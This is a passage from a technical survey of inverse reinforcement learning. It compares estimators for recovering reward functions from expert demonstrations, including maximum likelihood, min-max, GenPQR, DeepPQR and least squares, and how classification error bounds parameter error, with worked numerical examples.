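The more predictable the expert, the less precisely the demonstrations determine θ. At θ = 5, almost all the information about the size of θ comes from two or three unusual choices. If the expert takes the second action three times in 400, the estimate is log(397/3) = 4.89, but if it does so only once, the estimate is 5.99. The second action has a 7 per cent chance of never appearing. If it never appears, the likelihood keeps rising with θ, and only the limit B_θ keeps the estimate finite. The standard error of 0.61 is therefore only a rough guide with 400 choices, which is well below the theorem's minimum sample size.

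A less random expert can be harder to learn from, even though βd/n shrinks as β falls. Suppose θ = 1 and there are 400 demonstrations. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts βd/n by a factor of ten, but the large-sample standard error for θ rises from 0.11 to 0.74. At β = 0.1, the second action would be missing from about 98 per cent of such data sets (own calculation). The bound falls because the curvature norm gives almost no weight to errors in θ that barely change the expert's behaviour.

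### The cost of luck

Under random dynamics, the min-max estimator can be much less precise than maximum likelihood. We can make the two-room example random by replacing discounting with a 0.1 probability that the demonstration ends after each step. The expert's planning problem stays the same, because the probability of reaching a later step equals the discount previously applied to that step.

This example uses one feature for staying in A and one for staying in B. The next table gives large-sample standard errors for 400 demonstrations starting in A (own calculation).

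| Feature | True weight | Standard error, likelihood | Standard error, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Staying in B | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The effective dimension of the min-max estimator rises from 2 to about 23, and the estimator needs roughly 17 to 21 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same precision. A demonstration that happens to run long contains more stays in both rooms, which raises φ̂ and both estimated weights, although the extra length gives no information about what the expert wants. The likelihood depends only on what the expert did in each room, so the length of a demonstration does not bias it in this way.

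The likelihood estimate is easy to compute here because each pair of staying probabilities corresponds to exactly one pair of weights. One can count how often the expert stays in each room and solve for the weights. With many states and few features, this shortcut fails and the non-convexity matters.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could reach the lower bound under random dynamics, because its effective dimension is d, compared with d*/β for the min-max estimator on the same scale. They prove that its trajectories approach the expert's at a rate of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, but do not prove the corresponding bound for the parameters. They leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally efficient under random dynamics, even in problems with few states.

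*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the curvature analysis to an observer who watches the expert in a sequence of environments and can choose each one. The environments share a reward but differ in their dynamics. The curvature matrices of successive rounds add up, and with high probability the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate that is narrow in directions with high total curvature. The method first cycles through all the environments until every learnable direction has enough curvature. It then picks whichever environment would add the most curvature relative to what the data already provide.

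This rule ranks environments by curvature and doesn't account for how much the observed features depend on chance. In the one-step example with θ = 5, suppose the first action produces its feature only half the time. Its expected advantage falls from 5 to 2.5, so the expert takes the second action more often, and the curvature rises from 0.0066 to 0.0175. With 400 demonstrations, the standard error for maximum likelihood falls from 0.61 to 0.38. But the min-max standard error rises to 1.42, because the feature total now depends mostly on chance (own calculation). The rule would rank the random version higher, even though the min-max loss that Villin and colleagues use gives a more precise estimate in the deterministic version.

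### Computing the estimate

The results so far assume that the loss is minimized exactly. Early algorithms did this with two nested loops. Each time they changed the reward weights, they solved a complete reinforcement-learning problem to find the new softmax policy, which takes a great deal of computation in large environments.

Zeng and colleagues interleave the two tasks. In each round, they evaluate the current policy under the current reward and improve it once, making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q), with β = 1. They then sample one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy. For linear rewards, they add to the weights a small step size times the expert's discounted feature total minus the policy's. The policy must adapt faster than the reward so that it stays close to the softmax policy for the current weights.

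They prove that the number of rounds needed to reach an approximately stationary point, where the slope of the likelihood is nearly zero, grows as 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε. This also holds for nonlinear rewards, and they believe it is the first such guarantee for IRL. A stationary point is not always the best solution, but it is when rewards are linear, because the objective is then concave.

That concavity is consistent with the non-convex example because Zeng and colleagues define the likelihood as an average over unlimited expert trajectories, for which the luck terms cancel. If the algorithm instead draws repeatedly from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, its average step follows the slope of the min-max loss for that set. Under random dynamics, it therefore computes the min-max estimate rather than the maximum likelihood estimate its name suggests, and its statistical error is larger.

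The total error in the weights has two parts:

computed weights − true weights = (computed weights − θ̂) + (θ̂ − true weights).

The first part is optimisation error, which more computation reduces. The second is statistical error, which only more or better demonstrations reduce. In the one-step example with θ = 5 and 400 demonstrations, the standard error stays at 0.61 however long the algorithm runs.

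Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the computation as a game between one player who chooses rewards and another who chooses policies. A player's regret is how much worse its choices did in total than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both regrets grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds K, the average of the chosen rewards has a sample loss within order K^(−1/2) of the minimum. With n demonstrations, the statistical excess loss is of order 1/n, so this guarantee requires on the order of n² rounds to make the optimisation error equally small (own calculation).

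Another approach avoids planning for each candidate reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then uses least squares to select one reward from those that fit that policy. The data are one long trajectory with dependent states, instead of n independent trajectories. The reward need not be linear in known features, but the error depends on the size of the policy class searched in the first step.

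## Recovering a general reward function with classification and regression

A linear reward requires someone to list the relevant features in advance. If nobody can, the reward may have to be a neural network or another flexible function of the state and action. Fitting such a function by maximum likelihood is awkward because every change to the reward also changes the soft value function. At temperature 1, a softmax expert's reward has the form log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a], so one can instead estimate the policy first and then look for the V that satisfies the chosen normalisation.

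Lars van der Laan, Nathan Kallus and Aurélien Bibaut built a method on this idea, GenPQR ("generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward"), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, first posted in September 2025. It needs a classifier that predicts the expert's actions and a regression method run several times.

### The three steps

The data are recorded transitions (s, a, s′) without rewards. The user also chooses a normalisation of the kind described earlier, which consists of a reference policy ν(a | s) whose average reward in each state is a known number g(s). This policy is written μ in the earlier description and in the paper.

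First, a probabilistic classifier learns to predict the action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a | s).

The second step solves the equation

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ ν(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) | s, a], where the sum is over next actions a′.

This is the Bellman equation that determined V in the discussion of anchors, with the sign reversed and state-action pairs in place of states. It is linear in Q because ν is fixed, so there is no maximum or softmax to compute. One standard way to solve it is fitted Q-evaluation, which starts with Q = 0. For every recorded transition, the method computes the right-hand side using the current Q and the recorded next state, then fits a regression that predicts these values from s and a. The fitted function becomes the new Q, and the procedure repeats for K rounds.

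The third step is a subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ ν(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

To see why this works, write W(s) for the average Σ ν(b | s) Q(s, b). Substituting the equation for Q into the last formula gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − W(s) + γ E[W(s′) | s, a].

This is the general form of a reward that fits the expert, with V = −W. Averaging the third step's formula over the actions of ν gives g(s), so the reward also satisfies the normalisation. By the argument for anchors, only one reward both fits the expert and satisfies the normalisation.

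For continuous actions, a log density replaces the log probability and integrals replace the sums. A user who wants a different normalisation can keep the classifier and repeat only the second and third steps.

### The method in two rooms

If staying is the zero-reward action in both rooms, ν always stays and g is zero. With the correct probabilities, the method recovers the rewards found earlier for this anchor. The table also shows the result if the classifier estimates the probability of staying in A as 0.75 instead of 0.8 (own calculation).

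| | Estimate 0.8 (correct) | Estimate 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Q, stay in A | −2.23 | −2.88 |
| Q, switch in A | −7.85 | −7.62 |
| Q, stay in B | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| Q, switch in B | −2.70 | −3.28 |
| Reward for switching in A | −5.62 | −4.75 |
| Reward for switching in B | 4.23 | 3.65 |

An error of 0.05 in one probability changes the reward for switching in A by 0.87. About 0.22 of this comes directly from the log probability of switching. The other 0.65 comes from the log probability of staying. That changes by only 0.065, but the reference policy always stays, so the error recurs at every step, and at γ = 0.9 the discounted errors add up to ten times the original. The reward for switching in B also changes, by 0.58, even though the classifier is exactly right about room B.

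The choice of anchor affects how precisely one can estimate the reward. Suppose again that each demonstration starts in A and ends with probability 0.1 after each step. With 400 demonstrations and exact solutions of the Bellman equation, the standard error of the reward for switching in A is about 0.31. If switching is the anchor instead, the standard error of the reward for staying in A is 0.03. Much of this gap is due to the different sizes of the rewards. The first is −5.62 and the second is 0.95, so the relative errors are 6 and 3 per cent (own calculation).

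Stopping the regressions early causes a different error. After eight rounds with the correct probabilities and no regression error, the estimated reward for switching in A is −3.59. The estimate takes 59 rounds to get within 0.01 of −5.62 (own calculation).

### Two earlier methods

The idea of recovering a reward from a classifier dates back at least to 2012, when Klein and colleagues proposed structured-classification IRL. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expert's action value is a sum of the discounted feature totals that follow each action, with the same weights. A classifier can therefore score actions by these totals and adjust the weights until the expert's action tends to score highest, and the resulting weights are also the reward weights. A follow-up method, CSI, uses regression when the transition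 probabilities are unknown.

Klein and colleagues' classifier has to predict the right label, but GenPQR also needs accurate probabilities. Two classifiers that give staying in A probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both predict "stay". With staying as the anchor, the implied reward for switching in A is −1.06 for the first and −10.74 for the second (own calculation).

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepPQR, the direct predecessor of GenPQR. The method assumes a softmax expert and a single anchor action. It first estimates the policy, then learns the anchor action's value by regression on only the records in which the expert took that action. The log ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between the actions' values, so DeepPQR can extend the estimate to all other actions. A final regression estimates the expected value of the next state, which DeepPQR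 subtracts from the action's value to obtain the reward.

GenPQR uses the records of every action in its regressions, which helps when the anchor action is rare. Its third step has a closed form, so it no longer needs the final regression. It also allows any reference policy, not just a single anchor action.

Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines' decisions about which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, assuming that staying out of a market earns nothing. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. If the number of non-stop competitors in each market rose from 5 to 9, the predicted probability of entry fell for most airlines but appeared to rise for American. They attribute this apparent rise to factors missing from the data that affect both competition and entry. The Dallas result is plausible, but nobody knows the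 airlines' true rewards, so the study cannot show how accurate the estimates are.

### How errors reach the reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives two theorems that bound the error in the recovered reward. Both use the root mean square error over the state-action pairs in the expert's data, so errors on pairs the expert rarely visits have little weight.

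Theorem 3 applies to any classifier and any method for estimating Q:

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [Q error + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × policy error].

The policy error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true log π. The Q error is the distance between the fitted Q and the exact solution of the Bellman equation for the estimated policy.

C₁ and C measure how well the expert's data cover what the reference policy would do. C₁ is the largest ratio ν(a | s)/π(a | s). C multiplies C₁ by two similar ratios for states. One compares the states ν visits in the long run with those in the data, and the other compares the states reached one step after those in the data with the states ν visits in the long run. If ν visits states the expert never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

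The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears for the same reason as in the two rooms. Subtracting the Bellman equations for the true and estimated policies shows that the error in Q equals the policy error at the current step plus γ times the average error in Q at the next step. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself adds up the discounted policy errors along the path that ν would take.

In the two-room example, C₁ and C are both 2 when the data come from a long run of the expert's behaviour and staying is the anchor. Estimating 0.75 instead of 0.8 gives a policy error of 0.10. If Q is otherwise exact, the theorem guarantees a reward error of at most 1.89, and the actual error is 0.39 (own calculation).

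Theorem 4 adds the details of fitted Q-evaluation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [√C′ γ^K D + κ(ε + ρ_Q) + √(2/p) (1 + κ + γ√C/(1 − γ)) ρ_π],

where κ = 1 + γ√C′/(1 − γ).

| Symbol | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| γ^K D | Error left after K rounds, where D is the largest error in the starting guess for Q | More rounds |
| ρ_Q | Sampling error in each regression | More data |
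| ε | Bellman-approximation error: how badly the regression class can miss the exact target of a round | A more suitable regression class |
| ρ_π | Policy error, as the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated action probabilities | More data, if the classifier can represent the expert's policy |
| p | Lower bound on every action probability, true and estimated | Fixed by the expert and the classifier |
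| C₁, C, C′ | Coverage; C′ compares the data with what ν would reach from them in any number of steps, and is at most C | A reference policy closer to the expert's |

If the sampling errors shrink at the usual rate and K is large enough, the bound simplifies, up to constants and logarithms, to

√(C₁C)/(1 − γ) × [ε + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(pn))].

Here n is the number of transitions, and d_F and d_U measure the sizes of the regression and policy classes. Halving the sampling error takes four times as much data, as it did for linear parameters. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten, and returning the two sampling terms to their previous size would take a hundred times as much data.

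The penalty for rare actions arises because the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives them little weight, although the reward depends on the logarithm of their probability. If an expert with two actions takes one of them 1 per cent of the time and the classifier estimates 2 per cent, the divergence is only 0.003, but the log probability is wrong by 0.69. If that action is also the anchor and the same error recurs at every step under the reference policy, the error in Q reaches 6.9 at γ = 0.9 (own calculation).

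A rare anchor also worsens coverage. If the expert takes the anchor action 1 per cent of the time in some state, C₁ is at least 100. Since C contains C₁ as a factor, √(C₁C) is at least 100 too. Setting ν equal to the expert's policy reduces C₁ to 1, but the user must then know the average reward that this policy earns in each state.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

More demonstrations do not change the Bellman-approximation error ε. If the exact target of a regression is a curve and the function class contains only straight lines, more data lead only to the best straight line. Similarly, if the classifier cannot represent the expert's policy, ρ_π, which Theorem 4 takes as given, does not shrink to zero with more data.

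The logarithm of an estimated probability is unstable near zero, so users often clip the estimates from below. Clipping, too, can leave an error that more data does not remove. For example, raising a true probability of 0.001 to a minimum of 0.01 increases its logarithm by 2.3.

A wrong normalisation is harder to notice because the theorems measure error against the normalised reward, not the expert's true reward. If staying in B actually earns 1 but the user assumes 0, the true reward for switching in A is −14.62, while GenPQR converges to −5.62. An error of 1 in the assumed reward for one room causes an error of 9 in the other (own calculation), yet both rewards fit the expert's behaviour perfectly.

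### Tests on simulated experts

All the published tests of GenPQR are simulations by its authors in an environment adapted from the DeepPQR paper. The state consists of five continuous numbers, there are five actions unless stated otherwise, γ is 0.9, and each trajectory has ten steps. The simulated expert follows a softmax policy with the temperature that both methods assume, and the anchor action's true reward is zero. The authors repeated each test with 100 random seeds.

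The first test gave both methods the same estimated policy and compared the mean squared error of their rewards, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Training trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |

The authors call the anchor "rare" in the first two rows, although 16 per cent is close to the 20 per cent expected from uniform choice among five actions. GenPQR's advantage is large with 200 trajectories and small with 2,500, where the two intervals overlap.

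Another test used 1,000 trajectories and varied the components. Some versions estimated the policy by behavioural cloning and others by adversarial IRL (AIRL; Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018), which trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The last column shows each policy's average negative log-likelihood on new actions, where higher is worse.

| Method | Reward error | Prediction loss |
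|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, cloning, neural network | 0.37 | 1.546 |
| GenPQR, AIRL, neural network | 0.63 | 1.608 |
| DeepPQR, AIRL | 0.79 | 1.608 |
| GenPQR, cloning, boosted trees | 1.07 | 1.546 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 1.624 |
| Log of the AIRL policy used as the reward | 3.40 | 1.608 |

Three of the methods share the AIRL policy, so they predict actions equally well, yet their reward errors range from 0.63 to 3.40. The choice of regression matters as much as the choice between GenPQR and DeepPQR. With boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees), GenPQR does worse than DeepPQR, but the trees ran for only four rounds and the networks for eight. Even with perfect regressions, the factor γ^K would be 0.66 after four rounds and 0.43 after eight, so early stopping may explain part of the remaining error in both versions.

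The authors then increased the number of actions from 5 to 40, keeping the number of trajectories at 2,500. The number of anchor records fell from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 with either policy estimator. This fits the explanation that DeepPQR's error grows because it learns the anchor's value from anchor records alone.

The last test combined two data sets from the same expert in an environment with 20 actions. The first contained 2,500 trajectories of states and actions, and the second contained states and noisy rewards but no actions. Neither determines the reward by itself, but together they provide the outcome-based normalisation described earlier, with ν set to the expert's policy.

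With 100 trajectories in the second data set, the error was 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 that GenPQR achieved with the zero-reward anchor and no outcome data. The error fell to 0.23 with 1,000 trajectories and to 0.21 with 5,000, compared with 2.25 for DeepPQR. When the authors supplied the true policy and the true average rewards, an error of 0.10 remained, all of it from fitted Q-evaluation.

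These results support the explanation of why GenPQR makes better use of the data than DeepPQR. The experiments do not test what happens when the reward assumed for the anchor is wrong or the expert does not follow a softmax policy, and none of them uses real behaviour.

### Choosing the smallest reward instead of an anchor

Of all the rewards that fit the estimated policy, the least-squares method of Belomestny and colleagues (December 2025) selects the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's long-run behaviour, so it needs no anchor.

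In the two rooms, this reward is 0.34 for staying in A, −0.65 for leaving A, −0.17 for staying in B and −0.56 for returning to A (own calculation). The rule always gives a unique reward, but there is no reason to expect an expert's true reward to be the smallest one that fits. Belomestny and colleagues therefore describe the chosen reward as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit.

This rule has the advantage of stability because, when the dynamics and the expert's visit frequencies are known, it is an orthogonal projection, which cannot enlarge a root-mean-square error in log π. Estimating 0.75 instead of 0.8 in room A gives a reward error of 0.08, compared with 0.39 when staying is the anchor (own calculation). The bound in the corresponding theorem has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), and its penalty for rare actions grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

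Belomestny and colleagues also work out how fast the error falls when the expert's Q is known only to be smooth. Let d be the number of state dimensions and σ the smoothness of Q, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With one long trajectory of N steps, a suitable neural-network policy class gives a squared reward error of order

(β²|A|τ/N)^(2σ/(2σ + d)),

apart from logarithms and other constants. As before, β is the temperature and |A| the number of actions. The mixing time τ measures how many steps it takes for the trajectory to forget where it started.

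For σ = 2, reducing the squared error by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions, 180 times in five and a million times in twenty (own calculation). With a fixed number of linear parameters, it would take only ten times as much. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on the exponent in the worst case, even if V is known and only the policy remains to be learned. Flexible rewards are therefore practical in high dimensions only if the problem has structure beyond smoothness.

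These guarantees assume that the dynamics and visit frequencies are known exactly. Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that can be computed from recorded data. It represents functions with a finite set of basis functions and learns their coefficients from a second, independent trajectory. Its error bound includes the policy error multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, so it lacks the stability of the ideal estimator's bound.

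### Correcting for errors in the first stage

Users of an estimated reward often want a single number from it, such as how much better one treatment policy is than another, with a confidence interval. Flexible classifiers make this difficult because their errors typically shrink more slowly than 1/√n, and an estimate that plugs in their output can converge just as slowly.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, address this with debiased estimation. They add a correction, averaged over the data, that cancels to first order the effect of small errors in the estimated policy and dynamics. The remaining error involves products and squares of those errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), these terms shrink faster than n^(−1/2), and ordinary confidence intervals become valid in large samples.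 Under their conditions, the estimator also has the smallest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions about the reward.

Comparing two policies in the same environment requires no normalisation, because log π can replace the reward. In the two-room example, always staying earns 9.52 more than always switching for an expert who starts in A. With 400 demonstrations of random length, as before, the 95 per cent interval would be about 9.52 ± 0.63 (own calculation). The correction is unnecessary here because simple counting already estimates both probabilities well, but it matters when a neural network must estimate them for millions of states.

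Van der Laan and colleagues also cover the value of a policy under a normalised reward and the behaviour of an expert who loses access to some actions. The intervals depend on every action having a probability bounded away from zero and on the classifier converging fast enough, which is hard to verify for a neural network. The intervals also take the normalisation as given, so they don't account for uncertainty about whether the anchor has zero reward.

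A similar correction helps when someone uses the recovered reward to plan in a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward is estimated first and then treated as known, errors in solving the first environment's Bellman equation pass directly into the second. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels this effect to first order, and results from a sepsis treatment simulator supported the comparison. However, the joint method requires demonstrations that include the states and actions that matter in the new environment, even if the expert had little reason to visit them in the old one.

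## When a small classification error means a small parameter error

GenPQR depends on a classifier that estimates probabilities. An exactly optimal expert with no ties leaves no probabilities to estimate, because it takes the same action every time it visits a state. A learner can still try to recover the parameters of its policy. Suppose the policy is

π(s) = the action a with the highest score f_θ*(s, a),

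where the observer knows the form of f but not the parameter vector θ*. The scores may be weighted sums of features or the outputs of a neural network. Even exact knowledge of θ* would not determine the reward.

The demonstrations supply labelled examples, each a state paired with the expert's action. The classification error of an estimate θ̂ is the probability, over the expert's states, that θ̂ predicts a different action from the expert's. The parameter error is still the distance between θ̂ and θ*. An observer can estimate the classification error from held-out demonstrations, but cannot measure the parameter error without knowing θ*.

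### Two classification oracles

Theoretical papers often assume an oracle, a procedure that returns a classifier with some guarantee, instead of analysing how to fit one. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, point out that fitting is hard partly because the number of mistakes a linear policy makes is a discontinuous function of its weights, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. Their oracle receives examples that list a cost for every action and returns the policy in a given class with the lowest total cost. If the expert's action has cost 0 and every other action has cost 1, this is the policy with the fewest mistakes.

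An ordinary oracle guarantees only a small classification error on new states, with probability at least 1 − δ. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, assume a stronger oracle. From n independent examples, it returns a parameter θ̂ with

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ E(n, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

In their setting, θ* may differ at each step of an episode, so they call the oracle once per step, and n demonstrations provide n independent examples for each call. They describe this requirement as "slightly stronger" than the ordinary one and use it to bound the return a learner loses. How much stronger it is depends on the class of policies and on which states the expert visits.

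### How fast the classification error falls

Suppose the expert's policy is one of M candidates, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all n examples. A candidate with a classification error above ε agrees with all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most M e^(−εn), so it is enough to have

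n ≥ log(M/δ)/ε.

For 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 991 examples (own calculation). Halving ε doubles this number but quadruples the number in Hoeffding's bound. The bounds differ because this expert never varies its choice, so one disagreement is enough to rule out a candidate.

Most classes contain infinitely many policies, and for these the Natarajan dimension replaces log M. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the size of the largest set of states that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of states if one can assign two different actions to each state so that every way of choosing one of the two at each state matches some policy in the class. When only two actions are available, the Natarajan dimension equals the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

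For a class with Natarajan dimension D, a learner can achieve a classification error of order

(D + log(1/δ)) × log n × log|A| / n.

Swamy and colleagues take this rate from *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013). According to *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022), choosing the policy that best fits the examples roughly achieves this rate when there are finitely many actions.

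If the scores are linear in d features, the Natarajan dimension is at most d. Shattering m states requires weights that can produce every pattern of signs on m feature differences, which is possible only if those differences are linearly independent. Jin (2022), in *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes*, bounds the dimension for decision trees, random forests and several kinds of neural network, so the ordinary guarantee also covers quite flexible policies.

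The rate assumes that the number of actions is bounded and that the class contains the expert's policy. With unlimited actions, some classes of Natarajan dimension 1 are impossible to learn, and the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension determines which classes are learnable. Cohen and colleagues show that if the class does not contain the expert's policy, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best policy in the class grows as D/ε² for small ε, instead of 1/ε.

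An accurate classifier may not correspond to any parameter in the class. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) constructs a class that can be described in terms of an expert who has marked half of d states. The expert takes an action that identifies the whole marked set in each marked state, and a default action in every other state. If the examples come only from unmarked states, a policy that always takes the default action predicts perfectly, but it is not in the class because every policy in the class marks half of the states.

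A learner that must output a marked set has to work out which states are unmarked, which takes at least order d/ε examples. A learner that may output "always take the default action" needs only order 1/ε for a fixed δ, because a single example from a marked state would reveal the whole set. With a thousand states, requiring the learner to output a parameter can therefore multiply the number of examples needed by hundreds for the same target classification error.

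### A threshold expert

A small classification error does not guarantee a small parameter error even when the classifier has a parameter, as a one-dimensional example shows. A mechanic inspects engines whose wear s lies between 0 and 1, and replaces an engine if its wear is at least θ* = 0.5. The score for replacing is s − θ and the score for keeping is 0. The learner's estimate θ̂ is the lowest wear at which it has seen the mechanic replace an engine. This estimate agrees with every example, and its classification error is the probability that an engine's wear lies between θ* and θ̂.

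If wear is uniform on [0, 1], that probability is the distance between θ* and θ̂, so the classification error equals the parameter error.

Now suppose that no engine has wear between 0.4 and 0.6, and that wear is uniform elsewhere. Every threshold in the gap predicts the expert's decisions perfectly. As the data grow, the estimate approaches 0.6, where the classification error is zero and the parameter error is 0.1. A learner that chose the midpoint between the most worn engine kept and the least worn engine replaced would get close to 0.5, but only because the true threshold happens to be in the middle of the gap. The demonstrations would look the same if the true threshold were 0.4 or 0.6, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.1.

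In a third case, engines near the threshold are rare but not absent. Let the density of wear be 4|s − 0.5|, which falls linearly to zero at the threshold. An estimate off by x then has a classification error of 2x². A classification error of 0.02 corresponds to a parameter error of 0.1, and reducing the classification error a hundredfold reduces the parameter error only tenfold, to 0.01.

The next table gives average errors for this learner (own calculation).

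| Distribution of wear | Classification error, n = 100 | Parameter error, n = 100 | Parameter error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Nothing between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.1001 |
| Density zero at the threshold | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.0063 |

The average classification error is about 1/n in every row, so someone who tested only the predictions would see no difference between the three mechanics.

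In the uniform case, the parameter error falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n for a softmax expert's reward weights. Each of this mechanic's decisions shows for certain whether the threshold is above or below that engine's wear, whereas a softmax expert's choice only makes some parameters more likely than others. The faster rate applies to the threshold and gives no information about how much the mechanic dislikes replacing an engine too early.

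These cases suggest a general test (own formulation). For each distance x, let w(x) be the smallest classification error of any parameter at least x away from θ*. Then w(x) is x for uniform wear, zero up to x = 0.1 for the gap, and 2x² when the density vanishes at the threshold. If w(x) ≥ cx for some positive constant c, the parameter error is at most 1/c times the classification error, and both fall at the same rate. If w(x) is positive but grows more slowly than x near zero, the parameter error shrinks more slowly than the classification error. If w(x) is zero for some positive x, no amount of data can guarantee a parameter error close to zero.

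For a threshold policy, whether a small classification error means a small parameter error depends on how many states lie near the decision boundary. If the density of states is at least c everywhere between the true threshold θ* and the estimate θ̂, the parameter error is at most the classification error divided by c. If the density falls to zero as the kth power of the distance to θ*, the parameter error shrinks only as the classification error to the power 1/(k + 1).

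### Linear experts and the angle between two policies

A linear expert with d features and two actions takes one action when θ* · s is positive and the other when it is negative. Multiplying θ* by a positive number doesn't change the expert's actions, so we can require both θ* and θ̂ to have length 1.

Suppose the distribution of states is rotationally symmetric, so that every direction from the origin is equally likely. The two policies disagree when s lies on the positive side of one boundary and the negative side of the other. Only the part of s in the plane containing θ* and θ̂ matters, and its direction is uniform on a circle. If α is the angle between θ* and θ̂, the states where they disagree fill two opposite wedges of angle α. Out of a full circle of 2π, that gives

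classification error = 2α/(2π) = α/π.

The straight-line distance between two unit vectors is at most the angle between them, so the parameter error is at most π times the classification error. A classification error of 1 per cent means an angle of 1.8 degrees and a parameter error of about 0.031, whatever the number of features. If the classification error falls at a rate of d/n, the parameter error therefore does too.

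The result changes if the states vary much more in one direction than in another. For example, suppose the states have two independent normal features with mean zero, and the second feature's standard deviation is one hundredth of the first's. If the expert uses only the first feature and the learner weights both equally, their parameters are 45 degrees apart, at a distance of 0.77. They disagree on only 0.32 per cent of states (own calculation), because the second feature is almost never large enough to change the action.

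### The published condition for linear experts

Swamy and colleagues give a condition that covers more than two actions. The expert picks the action with the highest θ* · φ(s, a), where the features φ are known and θ* has length 1. For any parameter θ, take the action it picks in state s and subtract the features of another action a from the features of that action. The condition concerns the distribution of these differences over the expert's states. Compared with the uniform distribution on the half-ball

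{x : ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and θ* · x ≥ 0},

their density must lie between two constants, c_min > 0 and c_max < ∞, everywhere and at every step of the episode.

The paper states this in terms of the probability that at least one other action has its difference in a given region. With three or more actions, these probabilities need not add up across separate regions, so they strictly have no density. The proof needs only the weaker condition that every region's probability is between c_min and c_max times its uniform probability (own observation).

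The proof then follows the two-action argument. The learner disagrees with the expert when some other action's difference x has a negative product with θ̂. Such differences fill a wedge of angle α in the half-ball, which has uniform probability α/π. The classification error is therefore at least c_min α/π, which gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ (π/c_min) × classification error.

The lemma states the bound with 2π instead of π, but its proof gives π. For the classification error, Swamy and colleagues use a learner by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz with a rate of (d + log(1/δ)) log n / n. The parameter error then has the same rate, multiplied by π/c_min. This step does not use the constant c_max, which Swamy and colleagues use to limit how many states lie near a decision boundary.

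In the example with unequal features, the density of directions falls to 0.01 times the uniform density, so the inequality allows a parameter error of about 1.0. The actual error is 0.77 (own calculation), so the increase in error implied by the factor 1/c_min can be realistic.

The lower bound is a strong assumption because it requires the differences to reach every part of the half-ball. It fails whenever there are finitely many states and actions, since the differences then take only finitely many values. In the two-room example, let θ_A and θ_B be the scores for staying in A and B, and let switching rooms score zero. An expert who always heads for A shows only that θ_A is positive and θ_B is negative. Two parameter vectors of length 1 with these signs can be almost 1.41 apart and still lead to the same choice in both rooms (own calculation).

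The condition is also not necessary. The conversion works perfectly for the mechanic with uniform wear, even though most of the half-disc is empty. The feature differences have the form (s, −1) or (−s, 1), so they lie on two line segments (own observation). In this example, the conversion depends on having enough engines near the threshold, and engines with no wear are irrelevant. A condition restricted to states near the decision boundary would fit such cases better, as long as something else ruled out parameters far from the truth.

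### Different parameters with the same policy

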